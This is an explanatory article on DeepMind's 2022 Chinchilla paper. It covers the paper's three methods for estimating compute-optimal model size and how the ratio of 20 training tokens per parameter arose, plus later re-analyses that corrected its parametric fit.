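# The Chinchilla paper (Hoffmann et al. 2022): its three methods and the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter

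## What did the Chinchilla paper ask, and what was believed before it?

The Chinchilla paper is a 2022 study by the AI laboratory DeepMind on how to divide a fixed amount of computing between the size of a language model and the amount of text it trains on. A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Training the largest models is so expensive that a developer usually gets only one attempt, and so has to choose the model's size and the amount of text beforehand.

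Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, concluded that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion, so a model twice as large should be trained on twice as much text. By that standard, the largest models of the time were too large for the amount of text they were trained on. To test this, the team trained Chinchilla, a model a quarter the size of DeepMind's own Gopher, using about the same amount of compute. Chinchilla beat Gopher on nearly every test.

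The paper has 22 authors, four of whom (Jordan Hoffmann, Sebastian Borgeaud, Arthur Mensch and Laurent Sifre) share equal credit. Hoffmann and colleagues posted it on the preprint server arXiv on 29 March 2022 and presented it later that year at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The conference version may be listed as *An empirical analysis of compute-optimal large language model training*, the title cited in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025). Several of the authors had also worked on the Gopher paper, which came out only in December 2021, so DeepMind was partly correcting its own recent work.

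### Parameters, tokens and loss

A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers inside a model, and N is the number of parameters it has. Training adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's predictions. DeepMind's N includes the embeddings, the parameters that turn each piece of text into a list of numbers. Earlier work at OpenAI left them out. Embeddings are a small share of the parameters in a large model.

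Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Software first converts the text into a sequence of tokens from a fixed vocabulary. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) describes this step for Gopher, whose vocabulary had 32,000 entries. The web text that OpenAI used for its scaling research had about 1.4 tokens per word. D is the number of tokens a model trains on, which can be much smaller than the number the developer has available.

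At every position in a text, the model gives each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The loss, L, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that did come next, averaged over many positions. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. A model that gave equal probability to each of 32,000 tokens would have a loss of about 10.4. The loss can't reach zero, because text can't be predicted perfectly.

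In *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B*, Smith, Patwary and colleagues (2022) report, for example, that the loss of their 530-billion-parameter model was 3.15 after 1 billion tokens, 2.31 after 12 billion and 1.85 after 270 billion. The typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave the right token therefore rose from 4% to 10% to 16%. The loss fell by 0.84 over the first 11 billion extra tokens, but by only 0.46 over the next 258 billion.

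Researchers usually describe such diminishing returns with a power law, in which multiplying one quantity by a given factor always changes the other by a fixed factor. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that when text is plentiful, loss is proportional to N^−0.076, where N is the number of parameters. Doubling the parameters therefore multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whether the model started with a million parameters or a billion. A power law is a straight line on logarithmic axes, so it is easy to extend far beyond the data, but a small error in the slope can then produce a large error in the prediction.

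Training adjusts the model's parameters a little after each batch of text, and the learning rate sets how much. Developers raise the rate during a short warmup and then lower it along a planned curve, the learning-rate schedule. Gopher's rate climbed for 1,500 steps and then fell tenfold along a cosine curve. Developers have to choose the length of that fall before the run begins. If they stop a long run halfway, while the rate is still high, the loss is higher than if the run had been planned to end there. This effect is DeepMind's main explanation for why OpenAI had reached a different answer.

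### What a training run costs

Training compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) that a training run takes. The usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

and the 6 is easy to derive. To process one token, the computer uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, which makes two operations. It then runs the calculation backwards to find out how each parameter should change, at about twice the cost, which adds four.

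For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the sum is

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (1.4 × 10^12) ≈ 5.9 × 10^23 FLOPs.

The formula leaves out some of the computation, mainly the operations that compare tokens with one another. Hoffmann and colleagues checked it against a fuller count for six models of 73 million to 6.8 billion parameters, and the fuller count ranged from 1% lower to 10% higher. For Gopher, the formula gives 5.0 × 10^23 operations, while DeepMind counted 5.76 or 6.3 × 10^23, depending on the method. So the paper's description of Chinchilla and Gopher as having the same compute budget is approximate, with a margin of about 15%.

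### The choice between size and text

Once C is fixed, so is the product of N and D, which means a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. DeepMind uses 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs as Gopher's budget. By the formula, that is enough to train a model with a trillion parameters on 96 billion tokens, 280 billion parameters on 343 billion tokens, 70 billion on 1.4 trillion, or 10 billion on 9.6 trillion. These models would all use the same amount of compute but reach different losses. The best split lies somewhere between the extremes, because a very small model lacks the capacity to use so much text and a very large one stops training when it has barely begun to improve.

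Hoffmann and colleagues state the problem formally:

minimise L(N, D) subject to FLOPs(N, D) = C.

The solution is a pair of functions, one giving the best N for each compute budget C and the other the best D. A model that uses these values is compute-optimal. If both functions are power laws, the best N grows as C^a and the best D as C^b. Since N times D must grow in proportion to C, a and b must add up to 1. Equal scaling means that both are 0.5. Much of the dispute between OpenAI and DeepMind is about the value of a.

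The Chinchilla paper assumes an unlimited supply of fresh text, so no training run has to repeat data. It also counts only the compute used for training, although a smaller model also takes less compute to run afterwards. The DeepMind team treats that saving as a welcome side effect and leaves it out of the calculation.

### OpenAI's answer in 2020

Kaplan and his co-authors, most of them at OpenAI, had already studied the same question. They trained models with 768 to 1.5 billion parameters (excluding embeddings) on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. From these runs, they estimated that the best model size grows as C^0.73 and the best amount of data as C^0.27.

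By this rule, a developer with ten times the compute should make the model about 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as much text. Those figures are DeepMind's. The rule's exponents give 5.4 and 1.9, which OpenAI rounded to 5 and 2 in its own paper. A thousandfold increase in compute would call for a model about 155 times larger, trained on 6.5 times as much text.

The reason was that, in the OpenAI experiments, larger models needed fewer tokens than smaller ones to reach the same loss. The most efficient use of compute was therefore to train a large model and stop early, when its loss was still about 10% above where it would eventually have settled. Kaplan and colleagues calculated that, compared with the usual practice of training almost to the end, this would reach the same loss with 2.7 times the parameters and 65% less compute, and they wrote that "big models may be more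 important than big data."

They also recognized that their law for compute and their law for data could not both hold forever. At some point, the compute law would predict a lower loss than the data law allowed for so little text. They estimated that this would happen at about 10^4 petaflop/s-days, or 9 × 10^23 FLOPs, with an uncertainty of a factor of ten either way, and said their laws must break down by then. That much compute seemed remote in 2020, but Gopher's budget was close to it less than two years later.

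Follow-up work at OpenAI seemed to strengthen the general picture. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) found that the best model size also followed a power law in compute for images, video, paired images and text, and mathematical problems, with nearly the same exponent in every domain.

Two earlier studies had reached different conclusions. *One Epoch Is All You Need* (Komatsuzaki 2019) recommended a constant ratio of about 5 tokens per parameter, so that model size and training data would grow in equal proportion, as Chinchilla recommended three years later. But the ratio was based on only three models, of 18, 45 and 128 million parameters, which was too little evidence to justify a multimillion-dollar training run. The models' ranges of good ratios overlapped between 1.8 and 11.5, and 5 is roughly the geometric middle of that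 overlap. Kaplan and colleagues also noted that a 2017 study by Joel Hestness and others had found that data needs grow faster than model size, the opposite of their own result.

### The models that followed

OpenAI followed the advice of its own scaling study when it trained GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, cites the study as the reason to train "much larger models on many fewer tokens than is typical". It compares one of the smaller GPT-3 models, with about 3 billion parameters, to RoBERTa-Large, an earlier model with 355 million. The two took about the same compute, but RoBERTa-Large was trained on 2 trillion tokens (many of them repeats) and the GPT-3 model on 300 billion.

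Other laboratories then raised the parameter count but still trained on 300 billion tokens. The table shows the models that Hoffmann and colleagues list as the largest of their type at the time, with Chinchilla for comparison. The last column is the number of tokens per parameter, calculated from the other two columns.

| Model | Developer | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
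| LaMDA | Google | 137 billion | 168 or 768 billion | 1.2 or 5.6 |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | 175 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Jurassic-1 | AI21 Labs | 178 billion | 300 billion | 1.7 |
| Gopher | DeepMind | 280 billion | 300 billion | 1.1 |
| MT-NLG 530B | Microsoft and Nvidia | 530 billion | 270 billion | 0.5 |
| Chinchilla | DeepMind | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 |

LaMDA has two entries because the Chinchilla preprint lists 168 billion training tokens for it and the NeurIPS version lists 768 billion. Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, put the whole dataset at 2.81 trillion tokens, so either figure is possible. Even the higher one leaves LaMDA far below Chinchilla's ratio, so the discrepancy does not affect the argument.

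The ratios were low because labs kept the amount of training text constant as they built bigger models. OpenAI trained all eight sizes of GPT-3 on the same 300 billion tokens, so the smallest, with 125 million parameters, got 2,400 tokens per parameter and the largest got 1.7. DeepMind did the same with Gopher and its smaller relatives. No one had picked a ratio near 1 as the best one. A shortage of text wasn't the reason either, at least at DeepMind, where Rae and colleagues had about 2.35 trillion tokens and trained Gopher on 12.8% of them.

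Taken literally, the OpenAI rule, which was the accepted theory in 2020, implied that GPT-3 and Gopher should have been even larger and trained on fewer tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues calculate that the rule gives a model of 4.68 billion parameters for a budget of 10^21 FLOPs. Scaling that up with the exponent of 0.73 gives about 310 billion parameters for GPT-3's budget and about 480 billion for Gopher's, with fewer than about 200 billion tokens in each case. DeepMind estimated that the best size for Gopher's budget was 40 to 70 billion parameters.

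## How did the three methods estimate the best model size?

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models smaller than Gopher, worked out which sizes did best at small compute budgets, and extended the trend to Gopher's budget. They did not test different sizes at Gopher's budget because each trial would have used as much compute as Gopher. They analysed the results in three ways, called Approaches 1, 2 and 3. The largest budget in Approach 2 was 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, about 1/190 of Gopher's, so the estimates for Gopher's budget depend on a long extrapolation.

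The main runs all used MassiveText, the text collection used to train Gopher, and none of them got through all of it. Each batch was therefore new to the model, which had no chance to memorise it. This made the training loss as fair a test as the loss on held-out text, so the team used it as their measure.

The paper lists 50 model sizes, from 44 million to 16.2 billion parameters, and the team trained many of them several times for different lengths. The team relied on existing rules of thumb for the other settings, such as the batch size and the peak learning rate, so the "best size" is the best given those settings. The printed parameter counts are also slightly uncertain. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* recalculated them from the models' dimensions with a standard formula and got lower numbers for all 50, by 3.6% to 15.2%. But when it repeated the Approach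 3 fit with the recalculated counts, none of the fitted constants changed significantly.

### Matching the schedule to the run

All three methods rely on the finding that a model's final loss is worse when its learning-rate schedule is much longer than its training run. DeepMind tested cosine schedules that were the same length as the run and 1.1, 1.25, 1.5, 2 and 5 times as long. With the longer schedules, the learning rate was still high when training stopped. Overshooting by up to 25% did little harm, but beyond that the final loss was clearly worse. The pattern was the same with a second run length. DeepMind also varied how far the learning rate fell. Lowering it tenfold worked slightly better than lowering it to zero, and lowering it only fivefold was clearly worse.

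OpenAI had used one learning-rate schedule length for all its models, which inflated the losses it measured partway through its runs. To avoid this, DeepMind had to train each model from scratch for every training length it wanted to study.

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) repeated the schedule test on a different dataset and again found that, at each run length, the cosine schedule of that length gave the best result. The paper also describes a schedule that keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only in the last 20% or so. The final loss matches that of a well-tuned cosine schedule. With this schedule, a researcher can make one long run and branch off a short cooldown wherever a result is needed. DeepMind's experiments would have taken much less compute this way.

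### Approach 1: the envelope of the training curves

For Approach 1, the team trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters. They trained each size four times with different schedule lengths, the longest 16 times the shortest. Each run produced a curve of loss against compute, which the team smoothed and interpolated to get the loss at any amount of compute within the run.

The lower edge of the plotted curves, called the envelope, shows the lowest loss that any run reached for a given amount of compute. At each of 1,500 compute values, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, DeepMind recorded which model had the lowest loss and how many tokens it had processed. It then fitted two power laws, one relating model size to compute and the other relating token count to compute. Both exponents were 0.50, which implies that model size and token count should grow in the same proportion as compute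 increases.

Every point on the envelope came from the last 15% of a run, when the learning rate had nearly finished falling, so the inflated losses from the middle of runs did not affect the result. However, the 1,500 points amount to fewer than 1,500 independent estimates, because neighbouring points often lie on the same curve and the best size can only be one of the sizes that the team trained.

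DeepMind also ran a small direct test. For a budget of 10^21 FLOPs, Approach 1 gives an optimal size of 2.86 billion parameters, and OpenAI's rule gives 4.68 billion. The team trained models of 2.80 and 4.74 billion parameters with the same ratio of depth to width. By the 6ND formula, this budget allows about 60 billion training tokens for the smaller model and 35 billion for the larger. The smaller model finished with the lower loss. The budget is within the range of the Approach 1 runs, so the test is good evidence against OpenAI's rule at that scale but doesn't show that DeepMind's trend continues at much larger budgets.

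### Approach 2: IsoFLOP profiles

Approach 2 answers the question more directly. The team chose nine compute budgets, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, and spent each of them on models of many different sizes, up to 16 billion parameters. Once the budget and the size are fixed, so is the number of tokens: D = C / 6N. At 3 × 10^21 FLOPs, for example, a model with 1 billion parameters gets

3 × 10^21 / (6 × 10^9) = 500 billion tokens,

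while one with 5 billion parameters gets 100 billion tokens and one with 16 billion gets about 31 billion. Each run had a schedule of matching length, and the team recorded only its final loss. This gives far fewer data points than Approach 1, but each of them describes a fully trained model.

Plotting the final loss against model size for one budget gives an IsoFLOP profile, a valley with poor results at both ends. The team fitted a parabola to each valley to locate the bottom. Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, write the parabola as

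L = p(log N)² + q(log N) + r,

which is lowest where log N = −q/2p. The nine budgets give nine best sizes, and a power law through them has an exponent of 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens. At 3 × 10^21 FLOPs it puts the best size at about 4.8 billion parameters, close to the middle model in the example.

The method assumes that the valley is a parabola on a logarithmic scale, but it makes no assumption about why the loss depends on size and data as it does. Any smooth valley looks like a parabola near the bottom, but a real one can be steeper on one side than the other. Czech and colleagues show that this shifts the estimated minimum slightly.

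DeepMind repeated Approach 2 on two other datasets, C4 (a public collection of web pages) and code from GitHub, using four compute budgets for each. The exponents for parameters and tokens were 0.50 and 0.50 on C4, and 0.53 and 0.47 on GitHub. For Gopher's budget, the two fits gave best sizes of 73 and 59 billion parameters. The agreement is notable because code is much more predictable than prose and had far lower losses. However, both datasets are part of MassiveText and the team used the same tokenizer for them, so they are not a fully independent check.

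### Approach 3: a formula for the loss

Approach 3 takes the final losses of all the runs in Approaches 1 and 2 and fits a single formula to them:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss that even the best possible model with N parameters would have because of its limited size. B/D^β is the further loss from training on only D tokens. The formula assumes that the effects of limited size and limited data add up, and that each shrinks as a power law.

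There is some theory behind this form. For simple networks with two layers, mathematicians expect the size term to shrink in proportion to 1/N^0.5, and for the kind of step-by-step training that language models undergo, 1/D^0.5 is the best guaranteed rate for the data term. The exponents that DeepMind found are both lower than 0.5:

L(N, D) = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

A loss of 1.69 nats means that a model gives the right token a typical (geometric mean) probability of 18%. By this estimate, no model could do better on MassiveText, however large it was and however long it trained.

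*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil et al. 2024) gives more exact exponents, 0.3392 and 0.2849, taken from comments in the source files of DeepMind's paper. With these exponents, the formula gives the following losses for the three example models above, all trained with 3 × 10^21 FLOPs.

| Parameters | Tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss, including E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
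| 1 billion | 500 billion | 0.36 | 0.19 | 2.24 |
| 5 billion | 100 billion | 0.21 | 0.30 | 2.20 |
| 16 billion | 31 billion | 0.14 | 0.42 | 2.25 |

The smallest model's loss is higher mainly because the model is small, and the largest model's mainly because it has too little data. But the total losses differ by only about 0.05 nats, although the largest model is 16 times the size of the smallest. Missing the best size by a factor of two therefore raises the loss only slightly. The best size is also hard to measure, because when the loss changes so little with size, a small amount of noise can shift the estimate a long way.

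To find the five constants, DeepMind compared the logarithm of the predicted loss with the logarithm of the observed loss for each run. It then minimised the sum of a penalty called the Huber loss. For a difference of z, the penalty is

z²/2 if |z| is at most δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) if it is larger.

The fit penalizes small errors by their square, as in ordinary curve fitting, but large errors only in proportion to their size, so a few odd runs can't dominate it. DeepMind set the threshold between the two, δ, to 0.001, which corresponds to a prediction error of about 0.1%. A run that misses by 1% counts about a fifth as much as it would under the squared penalty. With larger values of δ, the formula fitted the small runs too closely and predicted larger ones badly.

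The penalty has many local minima, and a standard optimiser stops in the one nearest its starting point. The team therefore ran it from 4,500 starting points, made up of every combination of five values each for α, β and the logarithm of E and six values each for the logarithms of A and B, and kept the best result. This procedure is still common, but it doesn't guarantee a unique answer. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, used a similar procedure on four published sets of training runs, including points from DeepMind's paper. In each set they found other constants that fitted the data at least as well, but the predictions of the compute needed to reach a given loss at much larger scales differed by a factor of 14 to 146.

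### Deriving the best size from the formula

Once the constants are known, calculus gives the best size for any budget. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is C/6N, and the loss depends on N alone:

L = E + A × N^−α + B × (6N/C)^β

At the lowest point the slope is zero. Differentiating with respect to N, setting the result to zero and multiplying by N gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β.

The left side measures how much the loss falls when the model grows by 1%, and the right side how much it falls when the data grow by 1%. At the best split the two are equal, so there is nothing to gain by moving compute from one to the other. Replacing D with C/6N again and solving for N gives

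N = G × (C/6)^a and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^b,

where

a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)).

The best model size and the best amount of data are therefore exact power laws in compute, and they grow at the same rate only if α and β are equal. DeepMind's β is smaller, so the data term shrinks more slowly and more of any extra compute should go to data. The resulting exponents are a = 0.46 for parameters and b = 0.54 for tokens. Under this formula, a thousandfold increase in compute multiplies the best number of parameters by about 23 and the best number of tokens by about 43, while equal scaling would multiply both by about 32.

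For Gopher's budget, C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22. With the more exact exponents, G is about 1.30 and a is about 0.4565. These values give a best size of 40 billion parameters, the figure DeepMind reports. The rounded exponents printed in the paper would give 32 billion.

### How closely the estimates agree

The table gives each approach's exponents and the best model size it implies for Gopher's compute budget. The intervals run from the 10th to the 90th percentile of 100 repeated fits, each using a random 80% of the data.

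| Approach | a (parameters) | b (tokens) | Interval for a | Interval for b | Best size for Gopher's budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Envelope of training curves | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.488 to 0.502 | 0.501 to 0.512 | 67 billion |
| 2. IsoFLOP profiles | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.462 to 0.534 | 0.483 to 0.529 | 63 billion |
| 3. Parametric loss fit | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.454 to 0.455 | 0.542 to 0.543 | 40 billion |

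All three values of a are far below OpenAI's 0.73. Approach 2 has the widest interval, but any exponent in it gives between about 55 and 80 billion parameters at Gopher's budget, starting from 4.8 billion at 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. An exponent of 0.73 would give about 225 billion from the same starting point. The approaches share many of the same training runs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate experiments would be.

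Approach 3 differs from the other two in having the lowest estimate and an interval only 0.001 wide. The intervals for a and b in its row can't both be right, because a and b must add up to 1. Besiroglu and colleagues later traced the narrow interval to an optimiser that stopped too early. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (Sun and Xiao, 2026) used points in DeepMind's own figure to get an interval more than forty times wider.

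Hoffmann and colleagues explained the low estimate differently. All three approaches assume that the best size follows a power law in compute, but the team noticed that the real trend bends. When they fitted separate straight lines to the first, middle and last thirds of the points on the Approach 1 envelope, the slopes differed. The bend suggests that the best models for large budgets are even smaller than a single straight line predicts. Approach 3 gives more weight to the larger runs, where the bend shows, because it fits the small runs least well and the Huber loss reduces their influence. The team left the curvature out of their fits and warned that they might still be overestimating the best size for large models.

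The Chinchilla paper also notes that all the runs behind these estimates used less than one full pass over the training data, so the estimates provide no direct evidence about training on repeated text. Chinchilla itself was trained on some repeated text. Its 1.4 trillion training tokens included about 1.24 passes over MassiveWeb (the web pages in MassiveText) and 3.4 passes over Wikipedia.

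## Where does 20 tokens per parameter come from, and has it held up?

The Chinchilla paper's best-known result, 20 training tokens per parameter, combines two claims. The first is that the best ratio of tokens to parameters stays the same as compute grows. This follows from equal scaling, because if the best N and D both grow as C^0.5, their ratio is constant. The second is that this ratio is about 20, and equal scaling is no evidence for that value. Komatsuzaki's 2019 rule also had model size and data growing in proportion, but with a ratio of 5.

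The formulas from Approach 3 (the parametric loss fit) make the difference clear. Dividing the best D by the best N gives

D/N = (1/G²) × (C/6)^(b − a).

If a and b are equal, the last factor is 1 and the ratio is 1/G² at every budget. α and β are then equal too, so 1/G² simplifies to (B/A)^(1/α). With α near 0.35, the exponent is nearly 3, so a 10% error in B/A changes the ratio by about 30%. It is therefore much harder to estimate the ratio's value than to establish that it is roughly constant.

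Small differences between the exponents matter less. With Approach 2 (the IsoFLOP profiles), where the exponents are 0.49 for parameters and 0.51 for tokens, a thousandfold increase in compute raises the best ratio of tokens to parameters by only 15%. With OpenAI's exponents of 0.73 and 0.27, the same increase would divide the ratio by 24.

### Reading the ratio from the paper

Hoffmann and colleagues never state 20 tokens per parameter as a rule. Readers took it from Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, and from two tables that list the best number of training tokens for models of various sizes. Dividing tokens by parameters in those tables gives the following ratios.

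| Parameters | Approach 1 | Approach 2 | Approach 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 |
| 175 billion | 21 | 25 | 69 |

Approach 1 (the envelope of the training curves) supports a constant ratio just above 20. In Approach 2 the ratio rises slowly, and in Approach 3 it more than doubles over this range. The main text prints only the Approach 1 figures and describes the others, which are in an appendix, as similar. That description is hard to defend for Approach 3, which gives 12 trillion tokens for a 175-billion-parameter model, over three times the 3.7 trillion from Approach 1.

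The paper also gives inconsistent figures for the 175-billion-parameter model. The text recommends over 4.2 trillion tokens and 4.41 × 10^24 FLOPs, or 24 tokens per parameter, while the table lists 3.7 trillion tokens and 3.85 × 10^24 FLOPs, or 21 tokens per parameter. In the appendix, the compute listed for the same model under Approach 3 is a tenth of 6ND, which looks like a misprint.

Chinchilla's own ratio was partly a practical choice. DeepMind estimated that the best model size was between 40 and 70 billion parameters, and chose the upper end because of "both dataset and computational efficiency considerations". A 40-billion-parameter model would have needed 60 tokens per parameter, or 2.4 trillion in total, slightly more than MassiveText contains. When DeepMind repeated Approach 2 on other data, the estimated ratio at Gopher's compute budget was about 18 for the web pages of C4 and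 27 for GitHub code.

### From 20 tokens per parameter to C = 120N²

Once the ratio is fixed, a developer can work out the model size directly from the compute budget. Substituting D = 20N into C = 6ND gives

C = 6 × N × 20N = 120N², so N = √(C/120).

At 20 tokens per parameter, Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10^23 FLOPs would train a model with 69 billion parameters on 1.39 trillion tokens, almost exactly Chinchilla's 70 billion and 1.4 trillion. Doubling the model size also doubles the number of tokens, so it takes four times the compute.

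The square root also reduces the effect of an error in the ratio. If the true ratio were 40 rather than 20, the best model for a given compute budget would be smaller by a factor of √2, or 29%, and the best amount of data would be larger by the same factor.

### The mistake in Approach 3

The high ratios from Approach 3 came mainly from a fitting error. Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research organisation Epoch AI, found it by reconstructing DeepMind's data from a figure. Each coloured dot in the figure is a training run. Its position gives the model size and compute, and its colour gives the loss. They converted the Chinchilla paper's PDF into a format that stores each dot's exact position and colour, then matched the colours to the scale beside the plot to recover the losses. The scale has only 256 colours, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01.

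This gave 245 of the more than 400 runs. The team set aside five with unusually high losses, all with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, and repeated DeepMind's procedure on the other 240, with the same formula, the same Huber threshold and the same grid of starting points. The result was

L(N, D) = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658.

β, the exponent for data, changes most, rising from 0.2849 to 0.3658. It is now close to α, so a is 0.513 and the formula agrees with the near-equal scaling of Approaches 1 and 2.

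Besiroglu and colleagues traced the poor fit of DeepMind's published formula to two causes. The first was rounding. DeepMind printed β as 0.28, which looks harmless, but D is so large that a small change in its exponent has a large effect. At 100 billion tokens, the rounding inflates the data term by

(10^11)^0.0049 − 1 ≈ 13%,

or about 0.04 nats. That is nearly as large as the whole difference in loss between good and bad model sizes in the earlier example at 3 × 10^21 FLOPs. Restoring the missing digits closed most of the gap between DeepMind's formula and the best fit, but the remaining difference was still far too large to be chance.

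The second cause was that the optimiser stopped too early. DeepMind had averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of summing them. Averaging doesn't change where the minimum is, but it makes every improvement hundreds of times smaller. The optimiser stops once the improvement falls below a fixed tolerance, so it stopped before reaching the minimum. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the paper's lead authors, confirmed this explanation publicly in 2024.

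Early stopping also explains DeepMind's narrow interval for a. In each of the repeated fits, the optimiser stopped soon after it started, so the answers barely differed. Besiroglu and colleagues ran their refits to the end and got an 80% interval about 0.05 wide, 50 times the width of DeepMind's. Because uncertainty shrinks with the square root of the number of training runs, matching DeepMind's interval would have required about 50² = 2,500 times as many training runs as the 240 used, or 600,000.

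### What the correction does to the ratio

The closed-form solution shows how much these errors matter. For Gopher's budget, C/6 is 9.6 × 10^22. With the refitted constants,

G = (0.3478 × 482.01 / (0.3658 × 2085.43))^(1/0.7136) ≈ 0.120

and

N = G × (9.6 × 10^22)^0.5126 ≈ 72 billion.

Dividing 9.6 × 10^22 by N gives 1.3 trillion tokens. The table compares this with the same calculation for DeepMind's constants.

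| Constants | a | Best size | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, rounded as printed | 0.452 | 32 billion | 3.0 trillion | 93 |
| DeepMind, unrounded | 0.456 | 40 billion | 2.4 trillion | 59 |
| Refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.513 | 72 billion | 1.3 trillion | 18 |

The constants printed in the paper give a ratio five times as high as the refit's, which is close to Chinchilla's. The refit also explains Approach 3's low estimate of the best model size more simply than DeepMind did. DeepMind's explanation was that the best size stops following a straight line at large budgets. That may still be true, but the disagreement between the approaches is no longer good evidence for it.

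The mistake would have had a modest effect in practice. According to the refitted formula, a 40-billion-parameter model trained with Gopher's budget would have a loss only about 0.003 nats above the best possible. A developer who chose the right size could reach the same loss with about 11% less compute. The error grows with scale, though. At 10^26 FLOPs, DeepMind's unrounded constants give 92 tokens per parameter, while the refitted ones give 16.

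The refit is less certain than its agreement with Chinchilla suggests. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that, for budgets of 10^26 FLOPs or more, their fit is consistent with any ratio from 4 to 40. The result also depends on leaving out the five odd runs of the 245. With those runs included, they report a best ratio of 25.6, but the constants they print for that fit give only about 6 at Gopher's budget. There is a reasonable case for excluding runs with so few tokens per parameter, since they are far from any plausible optimum, but nobody has explained why their losses were so high. Because five runs change the formula's answer this much, the formula alone isn't enough to establish the ratio. The better evidence for a value near 20 is that Approaches 1 and 2 gave similar values without using the formula.

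### Three further re-analyses

A mistake in the parameter counts could also have distorted the ratio. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* tested the ratio using the printed counts, its own recalculated counts and a third set from a modified formula that reproduces 44 of the 50 printed values. The best ratio stayed near 20 with all three, and fell by only 0.6 to 1.2 for each tenfold increase in compute. Deliberately multiplying every count by the same factor moved the ratio up or down but kept it constant across compute budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count, which is roughly what happens when one study includes embeddings and another doesn't, made the ratio rise or fall with compute. All of these tests used Epoch AI's fitting code, so they show that the refit is robust to counting errors but do not measure the ratio anew.

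Approach 2 also has a flaw, which affects the ratio's value more than whether it stays constant across compute budgets. Czech and colleagues applied Approach 2 to noise-free data generated from DeepMind's published formula. It recovered the exponents exactly but underestimated the best number of tokens at 10^24 FLOPs by 0.3% to 5.1%, with larger errors when the tested model sizes were more spread out. The true loss curve is lopsided, which shifts the estimated minimum by the same factor at every budget. If the tested sizes are also off-centre by different amounts at different budgets, the exponents are wrong too. On data from Llama 3, Meta's 405-billion-parameter model, Approach 2 recommended about 60% more tokens than Approach 3. Czech and colleagues estimated the resulting waste at 6.5% of the training compute, or $1.4 million, with a 90% interval of $0.4 million to $2.9 million.

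For Chinchilla's own data, they estimate that following Approach 2 would waste 37.9% of the compute at Gopher's budget, or 12.5% after they removed off-centre points and budgets with no clear valley. These estimates depend on an Approach 3 fit to the unfiltered points being correct. When the same team checked their fitting code on 217 of the smaller Chinchilla runs, they got constants that imply a best size of about 124 billion parameters and 6 tokens per parameter. This is close to what the Epoch AI constants give with the five odd runs included. The 37.9% may therefore reflect a problem with the Approach 3 fit as much as one with Approach 2.

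Mlodozeniec and Frei raise a more general doubt about fitting such formulas. They developed a search that is guaranteed to come within a chosen margin of the best fit, and found that the standard procedure's fitting error was 2% to 180% above the minimum on four published sets of runs, including Chinchilla's. On artificial data, even two formulas with fitting errors within 1% of the minimum disagreed by a factor of 75 about the compute needed to reach a given loss, at 300 times the largest training budget. The comparisons on published runs held the ratio at 20, so they measure uncertainty about how good a large model will be, not about the best ratio, although both predictions depend on the same fitted constants.

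### Does the ratio carry over to other training setups?

Nothing in the theory makes 20 a universal constant. In the simplified case where α and β are equal, the ratio is (B/A)^(1/α), so anything that helps a model learn more from each token, such as cleaner text or a better optimiser, lowers B and with it the best ratio. If B fell by 10% and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall by about a quarter, from 20 to 15. Hoffmann and colleagues urged researchers to find training methods that raise α and β, which would generally change the ratio too. The ratio also depends on the tokenizer, because splitting the same text into fewer tokens lowers D without changing what the model reads.

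The evidence on data quality fits this reasoning. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek found in 2024 that the best ratio is lower for better data, as Besiroglu and colleagues note. The exponents DeepSeek fitted, listed by Czech and colleagues, also varied with the dataset. On an early version of DeepSeek's own data, a was 0.45 and b was 0.55, so a thousandfold increase in compute would double the best ratio. On a later version, a was 0.524 and b was 0.476, so the same increase would lower the ratio by 28%. On OpenWebText2, a public collection of web pages, a was 0.578 and b was 0.422, so it would lower the ratio by about two-thirds.

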